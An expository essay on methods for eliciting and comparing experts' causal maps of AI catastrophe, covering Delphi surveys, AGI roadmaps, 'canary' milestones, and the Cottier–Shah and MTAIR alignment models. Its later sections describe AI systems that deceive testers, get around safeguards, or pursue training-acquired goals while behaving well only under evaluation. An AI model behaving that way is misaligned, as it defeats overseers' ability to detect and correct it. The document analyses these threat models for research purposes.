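# Eliciting experts' own causal maps of AI catastrophe

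## Why experts would draw their own maps instead of filling in one

A causal map is a diagram whose nodes are events or factors and whose arrows show that one influences another. Political scientists and management researchers use these maps to record how a person believes the world works, and safety engineers use similar diagrams to trace how a plant or machine could fail. More recently, a few groups have applied them to how AI could cause a catastrophe, which in this literature means anything from a million deaths to human extinction.

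There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so research on them relies on expert elicitation, the structured collection of specialists' judgments. Most studies give every expert the same set of questions or diagram to fill in, written by the researchers. Alternatively, each expert can also supply the structure, by deciding which events matter, what leads to what, and which uncertainties would change their mind. Many arrangements fall between these two. For example, one person can choose the nodes, another can draw the arrows, and a third can add the numbers. In several of the AI cases, an analyst drew the map from what experts had said or written.

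### One worry in several notations

One familiar worry is that AI developers will race each other, shorten their safety testing as a result, and release a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend), leading to catastrophe.

As a cognitive map, this records how one person thinks. *Structure of Decision* (Axelrod, 1976), a book about political elites, used the term for a picture of a decision maker's stated beliefs about a particular problem. The arrows usually have signs. A plus means that more of the first factor brings more of the second, and a minus means that it brings less. Here the race has a minus arrow to testing time, testing time has a minus arrow to the misaligned system, and the misaligned system has a plus arrow to catastrophe. Multiplying the signs along the path gives a plus, so more racing makes catastrophe more likely. The expert may also draw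 an arrow back from the system in use to the race, because one company's launch spurs its rivals. Cognitive maps allow such loops. In a fuzzy cognitive map, each arrow also has a strength between −1 and 1.

A Bayesian network has no loops, so the arrow back to the race has to go. In exchange, each node gets probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. With invented figures:

| Node | Probability |
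|---|---|
| Developers race | 0.6 |
| They cut testing short | 0.7 with a race, 0.2 without |
| A misaligned system goes into use | 0.3 after short testing, 0.1 after full testing |
| Catastrophe | 0.2 with a misaligned system in use, 0.01 without |

The probability that testing is short is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The same calculation in the next row gives a probability of 0.2 for the misaligned system, and the last row gives 0.048 for catastrophe.

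*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes an influence diagram as a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions, whose values somebody chooses. Analysts commonly add a node for the value of the outcome as well. In the example, a regulator's decision to require full testing would lower the chance of catastrophe from 4.8 to 2.9 percent, and the value node would compare that gain with the disadvantages of delay. Many influence diagrams have no numbers and only show what a decision would affect.

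A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question, and a crux map shows how the answers to several cruxes bear on one another and on the final outcome. In the example, the questions are whether developers will race, whether testing catches misalignment, and whether people could still correct a misaligned system once it is in use. Someone who thinks testing never catches misalignment would write 0.2 in both halves of the third row of the table. The total would still be 4.8 percent, but whether developers race would no longer affect it, so that question would not be a crux for that person. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each event is labeled with how much it would change the probability of one final outcome.

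### From an outcome to a checked map

Mapping tends to follow the same order in any notation. The first step is to specify the outcome. The Open University's instructions for cognitive maps begin with a title that defines the core problem. For AI, that title has to be exact, because an expert who pictures a million deaths by 2030 and one who pictures extinction by 2100 may draw different maps without disagreeing about anything. The nodes, the arrows, and the signs or numbers come next. Finally, the expert reviews and corrects the map.

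When a researcher draws the map, the middle steps require a good deal of judgment. Pyrko and Dörfler, in *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, worked from 29 one-hour interviews in Scotland's National Health Service. The interviewees supplied most of the nodes, as short statements in their own words. The researchers drew the arrows, guided by phrases such as "because" and "in order to", and nobody supplied numbers. The researchers also added some statements and links of their own, in a different colour so that readers could remove them. In his first attempts, the mapper got about 35 statements from each interview. After redoing the maps twice from scratch, he got 70 to 100. The size of an "expert's map" therefore depends partly on who draws it, which is a good reason for the final check with the expert.

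One of their tidying rules needs particular care with catastrophes. If a map already runs from A to B to C, the mapper deletes a direct arrow from A to C that only summarises the chain. This is sensible, but only the expert can say whether the arrow summarises the chain or stands for a second mechanism that skips B. If it stands for a second mechanism, deleting it removes one of the expert's beliefs from the map.

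(Pyrko and Dörfler call one interviewee's diagram a cognitive map and keep "causal map" for the merged diagram of a group. In the broader usage the second term covers both.)

### Structures that experts only fill in

By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected experts' ratings of 24 risks taken from an existing taxonomy. It was a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts. They rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, covering the five years to 2030. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted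 as catastrophic. Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

The experts in that study supplied every number but drew no arrows between the risks, so the results are hard to combine. They gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophe and "dangerous capabilities" 21.5 percent. But the study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. The first risk can therefore contribute to the second, and an expert could easily count the same disaster under both. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the joint probability of the 18 risks and that experts may have "envisioned a different causal pathway" to the same threshold.

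In one small case, the study's form also had no place for the experts' answer. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covered harm to AI systems. Experts rated the risk anyway, and several explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgment of the risk's importance. The team left the item out of its main figures.

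Other fixed structures do have arrows. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the researchers write a scenario, such as an attack by cyber criminals with help from an AI model, and break it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps of the attack and the damage. Experts then estimate these quantities. For each one, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss and revise their estimates. They repeat this for about five levels of AI capability, each defined by the hardest test task the model can solve. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a model at a given level is to develop the malware. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

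Specialists review these scenarios, so they can correct the structure. To test the review process, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and only falsified numbers. A missing arrow is harder to notice than a wrong number because nothing on the page draws the reviewer's attention to it.

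Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap. For simplicity, they set their "leak" term to zero, though modellers normally include one to represent the probability that the outcome arrives by a route outside the model. They also point out that in a detailed model, experts who estimate a narrow step may each imagine a different mechanism for it, and the combined figure may then not describe any coherent scenario.

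### Two experts who both say 10 percent

Two experts can have a structural disagreement, about which nodes and arrows belong in the map, or a parametric disagreement, about which numbers to attach to a map whose nodes and arrows they both accept.

Expert A believes in a single chain. Developers build a very capable system (0.8), the system is misaligned (0.5), and nobody stops it in time (0.25). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of catastrophe is the product:

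0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10

Expert B sees two independent routes. The first passes through misalignment and has a probability of 0.04. On the second, with a probability of 0.0625, people use an obedient system to do mass harm on purpose. Catastrophe stays away only if both routes fail:

1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.0625) = 1 − 0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.10

Murray and colleagues use the same two rules, multiplying along a path and combining across alternative paths. A and B would give the same answer to a survey that asked only for the total.

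Suppose that new research halves the probability of the misalignment step. A's total falls to 0.05. B's first route falls to 0.02 and the second is unchanged, so B's total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9375, or about 0.081. The research therefore halves the danger by A's estimate but reduces it by less than a fifth by B's. If the researchers had given B a form with only the first route on it, they would have recorded 0.04 and wrongly concluded that B worries much less than A and expects the research to halve the danger.

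| | Before | After halving misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Expert B | 0.10 | about 0.081 |
| Expert B, on a form with only the first route | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Another expert, C, accepts A's chain but fills it in as 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, which again gives 0.10, though every figure differs from A's. A and C disagree only about the numbers, and the form handles that well. It shows all three differences, and halving the probability of misalignment lowers C's total to 0.05, just as it does A's.

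The researchers could partly fix the form by adding a leak term. A leak of 0.0625 would bring B's recorded total back to 0.10, but readers of the results would still not know what the other route was, so they could not think about how to block it.

The same distinction applies to one person's doubts. Barrett and Baum built a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it, for a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. They chose the nodes and connections from published literature and attached no probabilities. The tree includes two kinds of safety measure, those built in before such an AI starts improving itself and those taken while it does so. Barrett and Baum did not know whether either kind is enough alone or both are necessary, so they labelled the junction "AND/OR?" and treated it as uncertainty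 about the model, separate from uncertainty about its parameters. Suppose the two kinds of measure fail independently, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The probability that the AI's goals end up unsafe is 0.12 if both measures have to fail, and 0.58 if one failure is enough. Better estimates of the two failure probabilities would not settle which structure is right.

### Routes that another person left out

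Apart from the arithmetic, another reason to let experts draw their own maps is that drawing a path step by step makes gaps visible. *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe*, a 2020 forum post from Convergence Analysis, draws such paths for dangerous technologies in general. Its author chose the nodes and drew the arrows without using numbers or polling anyone. The first diagram is a chain: researchers develop hazardous information, it spreads, someone uses it, a harmful event follows, civilisation collapses, and the collapse becomes permanent or ends in extinction.

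The post then adds arrows that skip steps. The scientists who develop a pathogen may release it themselves, so the information never needs to spread. A laboratory accident can cause the harmful event without any deliberate use. And some disasters, such as a physics experiment gone wrong, could end everything without a period of collapse first. Each shortcut changes which precautions are worth taking. Limits on publication don't prevent a leak from the laboratory where the work began, and seed banks don't help if nobody survives.

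Comparing two such diagrams is useful because a researcher who never considered the jump from first harm to extinction will see that arrow on a colleague's diagram and either accept it at once or have to say why it does not belong. Diagrams without numbers are less useful to A and C, whose arrows match, because they need numbers to find where they differ. The comparison also does not establish whose diagram is better.

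Something similar happened with the risk-modelling method, for which Murray and colleagues selected scenarios partly by what had been common in the past. Experts suggested to them that AI might bring new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with AI-driven worms. The researchers concede the bias towards familiar scenarios but defend it over a twelve-month horizon, because they expect novel attacks to make up a small share of the risk in that time. That defence seems reasonable for cybercrime next year, but it is much weaker for a catastrophe with no precedent.

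### What the shared form does better

The most obvious objection to self-drawn maps is that nobody can average them. Saeri and colleagues could report means with confidence intervals, and could test for consensus on who is vulnerable and who is responsible, because everyone had answered the same items. With self-drawn maps, someone must first decide whether one expert's "misaligned system" is the same node as another's "AI with its own agenda". Formal measures of the distance between two maps exist, but they only work once someone has made that decision.

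Management researchers argued in the early 2000s about how to compare people's individual maps. Hodgkinson criticised a study that rated the maps' overall similarity, and wanted methods with some standard component. The reply, *On trees and triviality traps*, argued that the ratings suited the study's questions and that the proposed alternative did not. Both sides have a point, and for AI risk the right method probably depends on the purpose. A ministry that wants one number for each risk needs a standard list, but giving experts a list of routes to catastrophe defeats the purpose if the aim is to learn which routes they already have in mind.

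*Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) describes a compromise. The researchers fix the variables, ask each expert whether one variable in a pair causes the other, and look for the graph that best fits the answers. Everyone works with the same variables, so the maps are comparable. An expert who covered every pair would face a long questionnaire, since n variables make n × (n − 1) ordered pairs, which is 90 for ten variables and 552 for the 24 risks of the Delphi study. The method would also have missed expert B's second route unless somebody had already included deliberate misuse as a variable.

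*Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field* (Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, 2004) compared the pairwise method with freehand drawing. The pairwise method produced more elaborate maps, but participants found it harder, less engaging and less representative of their views. This could favour freehand drawing, or it could mean that freehand maps leave out links people would accept if asked, and the comparison does not show which.

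Experts who know their subject well may also draw causal arrows incorrectly. *DoWhy*, a 2021 paper on causal analysis software, notes that domain experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation, and that people who cannot express what they know as arrows may still be able to state constraints the graph must satisfy. As a remedy, it suggests repeatedly probing experts with what-if scenarios, which helps but means the interviewer is again shaping the map.

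A deeper objection is that experts may have no finished map in their heads to copy. Pyrko and Dörfler quote the saying "I don't know what I think until I hear what I say", and they think a map captures part of someone's thinking about one problem at one moment. Fiol and Huff lean the other way, arguing that many of the maps people use are ingrained assumptions that they don't know they hold, and that mapping reveals them. The type of question also matters. In the experiments in Shou and Smithson's *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, answers changed substantially depending on, for instance, whether the question concerned the structure of a causal system or the strength of a cause.

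Experts can also invent answers when they fill in boxes. An expert who has never thought about AI welfare, for example, has to make something up when asked to spread 100 points over five levels of harm to AI systems. But a blank page leaves more to invent, and a map made up in the session is weaker evidence of what experts believe, even if drawing it helped the expert. A simple check is to have the expert draw the map again a few weeks later without looking at the first one. A route that appears only on the first map was probably not a settled belief.

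## Maps of milestones and warning signs

Most routes to an AI catastrophe begin with someone building a very capable system, and researchers tried to map how that could happen before they mapped what might follow. Their maps show which abilities AI would need and which must come before others. The maps end at advanced AI rather than at a catastrophe, but as with maps of catastrophe, it matters who chose the nodes, who drew the arrows, and whether anyone can check the result.

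### A roadmap without roads

In October 2009, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised a meeting at the University of Tennessee for researchers to draw a roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad range of abilities people have. A technology roadmap typically shows one line of milestones from a known starting point to a desired result. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) recount in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that the group had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed target, and that existing approaches to AGI all assumed different initial states.

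They settled on human development from birth to adulthood as a substitute. They drew a grid with Piaget's stages of individual thinking on one axis and Vygotsky's ideas about social learning on the other. Before the workshop, participants had submitted test scenarios, such as learning to play unfamiliar video games, working through the grade-school reading curriculum, joining a high-school class, and making coffee in a stranger's house. The group placed seven scenarios on the grid by the level of human development each required, but otherwise "without any specific routes between them". The participants chose the nodes and took a rough order from theories of child development, but nobody drew arrows or attached probabilities.

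One participant, writing days later in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, said the reason was that nobody knew how intelligence works, which pieces of it are essential, or whether it rests on a few powerful principles or a jumble of techniques. Rivalry also mattered. *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that each participant argued for a roadmap that suited their own AGI design. An arrow from one ability to another implies that researchers should work on the first one first, so it favours some research programmes over others. Adams and colleagues make a similar point about competitions, where any fixed order of tasks would appeal to some schools much more than others. The participants probably had to leave out the arrows to reach agreement.

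AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports similar disagreement among 21 people at an AGI conference earlier that year. The disagreement was structural even with only four milestones (the Turing test, third-grade schoolwork, Nobel-level science and superhuman AI). Respondents agreed little on their order, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others.

According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the organisers were disappointed because they had wanted a single route and got many, with no way to tell in advance which was easiest. The list of milestones has held up fairly well. By 2019, some of the most impressive advances in AI were in video games, reading and grade-school tasks, which made up more than half of the roadmap, though the two researchers thought it debatable how much true progress these advances represented. The order has been less accurate. Most ten-year-olds can make coffee,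 so the coffee test comes before the high-school class on a scale of human development, but language models were passing high-school exams by 2023, when no robot could reliably make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Sticky notes, ribbon and simulated dates

Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought scenario network mapping would do better, so they adapted it. Dennis List had proposed the technique in 2005 for organisations planning under uncertainty. Participants build event trees by writing a technology on a sticky note in the middle of a sheet of paper, with whatever has to precede it on the left and its consequences on the right. They can break down any node they don't understand well enough into smaller parts. Joining many trees produces a lattice of crossing paths, so the group does not have to agree on one route.

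The adapted version has four sessions and needs 15 to 20 experts:

| Session | Hours | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Experts list the technologies behind current AI and its recent milestones, vote on them with stickers, and build event trees for the most important |
| 2 | 5 | Experts describe different visions of AGI; one group works forward from the present and another works backward from the visions |
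| 3 | 5 | The group joins the trees with ribbon, votes on what to keep, and builds new trees to fill the gaps |
| 4 | 3 | The group votes again, finishes the map of technologies, and adds a layer of milestones |

That comes to 240 to 320 hours of expert time, before anyone turns the wall of paper into a digital map. The experts choose the nodes, and the only numbers are their votes. It is less clear who controls the arrows. Experts place the causes and consequences within each tree, but the facilitator guides them in joining one tree to another. For the trees that fill gaps, the facilitator makes the connections without the group's input, because Gruetzemacher and Paradice consider these connections self-evident. That assumption is surprising, given that members of the field could not agree on the order of four milestones.

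They had tried the process once, with early-career AGI researchers, a large majority of whom found it very valuable. That is a good reason to run it again, but it isn't evidence that the map was accurate.

A scenario network has no dates. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) proposed judgmental distillation mapping to get them. The forecaster collects historical data, statistical forecasts, expert forecasts and scenarios, perhaps including the output of a workshop like the one above. They break this material into manageable pieces, write separate questions for different experts, and ask them to comment on the forecasts and on how the technologies affect one another. The forecaster then distils the answers into a single map of 6 to 30 technologies.

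Methods such as Delphi surveys or prediction markets give a range of arrival dates, with probabilities, for technologies that are close enough to forecast directly. To forecast more distant technologies, a computer picks a random arrival date for each near one, follows the arrows to calculate when the distant ones would arrive, and repeats this many times.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an advanced system needs both a better memory and a better planner, and arrives one year after the later of the two. Each component is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2032, independently of the other. Both arrive in 2028 in a quarter of the runs, so the system arrives in 2029 in those runs and in 2033 in the rest, for an average of 2032. If either component were enough by itself, the system would arrive in 2029 in three quarters of the runs and in 2033 in the rest, for an average of 2030. The forecasts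 for the components are the same in both cases, so the two-year gap comes entirely from whether the arrows mean that both components are needed or that either is enough.

Experts supply the judgments here, but the forecaster decides what the final map looks like. Gruetzemacher concedes that this lets facilitators bring in a good deal of their own opinion.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2020), a doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, demonstrates two new mapping methods alongside a survey, interviews, an analysis of publications and a Delphi exercise. It reports forecasts from two of the techniques. Experts supplied estimates and, in the Delphi exercise, proposed questions for later forecasting tournaments. The dissertation concludes that forecasting such a complex technology requires combining expert judgment, statistics and scenarios.

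Such a combination takes a lot of time and resources. Ross Gruetzemacher's 2019 comparison of methods calls scenario network mapping time-consuming and judgmental distillation mapping resource-intensive, and suggests that a forecasting team might manage one round of judgmental distillation mapping a year. Gruetzemacher travelled to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries for the dissertation, according to a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Few organisations would do that each time they updated a map.

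### Choosing the canaries

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) wanted maps for the narrower purpose of finding early warning signs, which they named after the canaries that once warned coal miners of bad air. They complained that surveys asking when advanced AI will arrive "cannot tell us why experts disagree or what would change their minds". Governments might at least be able to use a map of dependencies to decide which research to watch.

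Cremer and Whittlestone's method has three steps. The first is to collect milestones from experts, and their sensible rule is to ask experts only about their own field. Machine learning researchers should be asked about the limitations of the methods they use every day, because listing the milestones on the way to human-level AI would take them outside their expertise. Psychologists can say which human capacities machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone, defined as the ability to overcome it.

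Experts then draw the dependencies, either together as a group or individually before a discussion that merges their graphs. An arrow from A to B means, at minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. Finally, the experts look for canaries. A canary can be a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck, which is a milestone that every path to something important passes through. The experts and organisers decide how many arrows count as "many".

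*Artificial Canaries* has two illustrations, which its authors reprinted in a 2024 book chapter with the same title. In the illustration about election manipulation, they suggest asking people who run online influence campaigns what limits them, and then asking language experts to map how those limits could be overcome. They did not carry this out, and their example of a canary, software that detects the sentiment of a text, is only a suggestion.

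The other illustration used real interviews. Cremer had asked 25 experts, from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, what prevented current machine learning from reaching high-level machine intelligence. The paper defines this as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. The answers became 34 milestones, from grammar and common sense to conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the arrows themselves, without the experts, and attached no numbers. They call the resulting map "far from definitive". It led them to three canaries:

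| Canary | What it means | What it would help unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement | Building abstract, discrete internal descriptions and separating their parts | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge and reusing it in new settings | Learning from changing data, continual learning, reinterpreting old data, coping with environments where rewards come late |
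| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Causal reasoning |

The table includes only the arrows that the authors explain in words. They give a reason for each of the flexible memory arrows. For example, an agent cannot reinterpret old data unless it can retrieve and change what it stored.

Choosing canaries by counting arrows is sensitive to small edits to the map. Suppose a milestone counts as a canary if it has at least four outgoing arrows, and efficient learning (learning from small amounts of data) has three. One expert points out that efficient learning would also help an agent cope where rewards are rare, and the others agree to add that arrow. Efficient learning is now a canary, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

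Adding an arrow can also remove a canary. Positing unobservables would be a bottleneck if it were the only way to reach causal reasoning. But an agent might also learn about causes by experimenting, which would justify an arrow from active learning to causal reasoning. "Allows further progress" could mean that active learning is an alternative route, which would remove the bottleneck, or an additional requirement, which would leave it in place.

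The count also depends on how finely someone divides the milestones. The list separates learning from changing data from continual learning, but the two definitions are nearly the same, and both arrows have the same stated reason. Merging them would reduce flexible memory's arrows in the table above from four to three. The first canary combines abilities that the list gives as three separate milestones, which can raise its count but not lower it.

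Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that later research may add connections and so create new canaries. They suggest a low threshold for selecting canaries because missing a real warning seems worse to them than watching a false one. This makes the selection less fragile but lengthens the list, and they wanted canaries because attention is limited. They also worry that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on, and that some canaries may give little warning because the next milestones follow quickly.

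### The arrows after five years

Cremer and Whittlestone write that we can learn how accurate the method is only by trying it and tracking its predictions as research progresses. Enough has happened since 2021 for a rough attempt.

Several of the milestones no longer look like limitations. Language models wrote grammatical prose before the paper appeared, and by 2025 they could answer open-ended questions about images and discuss long documents. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and during 2026 AI systems began to prove research-level theorems. In the map, grammar and mathematical reasoning both depend on the first canary, so if the arrows are correct, AI must have acquired the right kind of internal representations.

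Models may have developed those representations, but researchers can only partly inspect a model's internal workings to check. If models do have them, the canary gave no visible warning before models could do the mathematics. If models can do the mathematics without them, the map's arrow from those representations to mathematics was wrong. Either way, a regulator watching that node would have done better to watch mathematics scores directly.

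Flexible memory is harder to judge because the answer depends on the definition, and the one-sentence definitions in the paper's appendix do not settle it. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) before they release it. After that, the model takes in new information through conversation, searches, and notes that it saves and reads later. With these aids, AI agents can work on software projects for hours, correct earlier assumptions, and apply what they found in one place to another. Someone who counts this as flexible memory can say that the abilities downstream of it arrived more or less as the map suggests, but someone who thinks continual learning requires lasting changes to the model itself would say that both the flexible memory canary and the continual learning milestone are still mostly missing.

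The map also has no node for training much larger models on much more data, which did a lot to produce these abilities. The closest milestone, scalability, is the ability to learn more *without* needing disproportionately more data and computing power. The interviews probably caused this gap. People asked about a method's limitations tend to name missing abilities, and an expert who expected existing methods to work at a larger scale would have had little to add. The rule that kept experts within their expertise may therefore have filtered out the most important route.

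A fair test would need a date and an agreed measurement for every milestone. Lists of achievements are easier to maintain. *road to agi*, a list of challenges on a personal website, records that its keeper ticked off eleven more in November 2026. But ticks only show that milestones have happened, and even their order is weak evidence about the arrows. If B arrives before A, A was not necessary for B, but A might still have helped, and an arrow on this map only has to mean that A helps B.

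### Causal maps inside AI companies

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from other safety-critical industries and recommends causal mapping as one of them. In causal mapping, a group of employees or outside experts brainstorms events related to a risk, clusters them, draws arrows between them, and looks for central events and feedback loops. The map usually has no numbers.

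They suggest two main uses. A company could map how dangerous capabilities enable or hinder one another, for example how a model's awareness of its own situation affects its tendency to seek power, and use the map to decide what to test. It could also map competition between companies, including the effects of an external audit system. With suitable software, experts could take part anonymously and remotely, which might let employees of rival companies work on the same map.

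Koessler and Schuett consider the technique fairly simple and not very time-consuming, but Cremer and Whittlestone warn that a map can be as much work as a full research project. The two pairs probably have different tasks in mind. A team can sketch the risks of one model in an afternoon, but defending the arrows between 34 poorly understood abilities would take much longer.

Koessler and Schuett also present an illustration as a finding in their review. In recommending causal mapping, they write that Cremer and Whittlestone "found" that representations, memory and unobservables may be particularly crucial, but do not mention that Cremer and Whittlestone drew every arrow themselves. A company that chose its safety tests on that basis would be relying on two people's hypotheses rather than the judgment of 25 experts.

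Koessler and Schuett assume that AI companies already draw something like these maps on whiteboards, but give no example.

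## The crux map of alignment debates and its expansion into a software model

The maps of milestones end when advanced AI arrives. In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped the arguments about what could go wrong after that and which research might prevent it. Their diagram, in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019), is a crux map of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends.

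Many of the nodes are disputed hypotheses written as questions, and others are arguments, scenarios and research approaches. Cottier and Shah chose the nodes and drew the arrows themselves, without numbers. They left out premises that most safety researchers already shared. They later thought they had picked ideas that were closely connected to AI systems working against humans and that someone had explained well enough for them to find plausible. These choices keep the map small but limit it to disputes that two researchers took seriously.

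Arrows labelled Yes, No or Defer show what each answer to a question favours. They represent evidence or looser relations, not logical proof, and many are not causal. Cottier and Shah wrote their reasoning beside some arrows and warned readers not to follow arrows they disagreed with.

One path starts with whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing its goals without limit. If so, Cottier and Shah think a catastrophic failure may be extremely hard to foresee, because such a system could deceive its testers or find a way around each safeguard. Researchers who accept this have a reason to seek something close to mathematical proof that a system is aligned. If advanced AI is instead a large collection of specialised services, as the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed, researchers can more plausibly rely on feedback and correct problems as they go. Others would defer the question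 until someone defines agency better. Two researchers who are equally worried about AI can therefore disagree about what to work on because they answer this question differently.

### The clutter budget

Drexler and seven other researchers commented on drafts. Cottier and Shah credit one of them, Ben Garfinkel, with pointing out why it can matter whether a sudden jump in AI's abilities comes before or after AGI. The map has a separate node for each case. After publication, anyone could comment, and the authors updated the post when a reader noted that researchers were replacing the term "inner optimizer".

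Arrows were harder to change. A reader asked why one ran from goal-directed AI to humans being outcompeted economically, and suggested that it should point to a failure to give the AI the right goal. One of the authors replied that, several months later, they could not be certain of the original reason, but offered a reconstruction. They added that the suggested link was not strong enough to include within the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow on this map can therefore mean that the authors saw a weak connection rather than none.

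Readers found larger gaps too. One pointed out that the map covered accidents but not deliberate misuse, and had no node for whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure. An author agreed that the question about developers was a crux. In October 2021, another reader, who was rebuilding the diagram as a network that could take probabilities, noticed that it had no arrow from specialised AI services to correcting course with feedback, although the authors' notes support much the same link.

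### Turning a question into a variable

By then a larger team was expanding the map. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, published eight forum posts starting in August 2021 and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). Cottier and Ross Gruetzemacher joined the team. The team planned to draw a more complete map first and then ask experts for numbers. Its members chose the nodes and arrows based on the literature and their own understanding, with comments from outside researchers, and different members built different parts.

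The team built the map in Analytica, a commercial modelling program in which a node can be a single variable or a module with its own diagram. Much of the model leads to or from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defines as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing that people do.

| Part of the model | What it covers |
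|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What evolution, history and current AI suggest about how hard intelligence is to improve |
| Paths to HLMI | Which methods could produce HLMI, and when |
| Takeoff | How quickly AI and the economy advance afterwards, and whether one project gets far ahead |
| Learned optimization | Whether training produces a system with goals of its own |
| Safety agendas | How much different kinds of research would help |
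| Failure modes | Which combinations of these lead to catastrophe |

Turning a crux into a variable takes a good deal of work. One dispute is whether AI will jump suddenly to HLMI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the fourth post, makes the answer depend partly on how many breakthroughs remain, because the last of only a few would cover much of the distance. The team gave that variable three values. "Few" means up to two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs, "intermediate" means three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 breakthroughs, and a "huge number" means anything above that. They had not settled what counts as a breakthrough, though. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that several are still needed, but suspect that each of his might correspond to a series of theirs.

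The arrows into this variable are also not all causal. One comes from the expected date of HLMI, which is evidence about the number of breakthroughs but not a cause of it. Someone who expects HLMI soon probably thinks few breakthroughs remain. Such arrows are reasonable in a model meant to calculate probabilities, but a reader who treats every arrow as a way to change the outcome will make mistakes.

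### Four steps inside one module

*Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization*, the fifth post, concerns systems that acquire goals during training. Suppose developers train an AI to find the exit of any maze, but every exit in the training mazes has a red door. The AI may learn to search efficiently for red doors instead. A mesa-optimizer is an algorithm, produced by training, that searches for ways to meet an objective.

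The module's output is the probability that HLMI has an unsafe goal of this kind and goes into use anyway. Four things must all happen. The probabilities here are invented, and each assumes the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | What affects it |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer | 0.5 | The training method, arguments about efficiency, analogies |
| Its goal fits the intended one only in training | 0.9 | Analogies, how the system represents the intended goal |
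| The mismatch is dangerous | 0.5 | Whether small errors tend to correct themselves, how harmful such goals usually are, deception |
| Nobody stops the system in time | 0.4 | Whether its overseers notice, whether they coordinate |

The product is 0.09.

The first step combines the analogies with a naive Bayes classifier, which starts from a prior probability and updates it on several pieces of evidence, treating each as independent of the others once the answer is known. The team uses three analogies: current machine learning, companies within economies, and humans as products of natural selection. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people pursue many other goals. Suppose the prior probability that HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer is 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. If the human case is twice as likely when HLMI contains one as when it doesn't, and the case of companies is 1.5 times as likely,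 the odds become 3 to 3, or a probability of 0.5. But people run companies, so the two analogies may partly be the same evidence. If companies add nothing new, the odds are 2 to 3, or a probability of 0.4.

Deception affects both the third and fourth steps. The post compares a deceptive system to an employee who works hard during a trial period only to get the job, then slacks off. A more trustworthy employee also studies what the company wants, but keeps trying to do it after the trial period ends. To estimate how likely a deceptive system is, the module compares how many ways there are to get each kind of system, how easily training produces each kind, and whether each survives further training. One argument for expecting deception is that a system with almost any goal could have a reason to deceive its trainers, while a trustworthy system needs a very specific goal.

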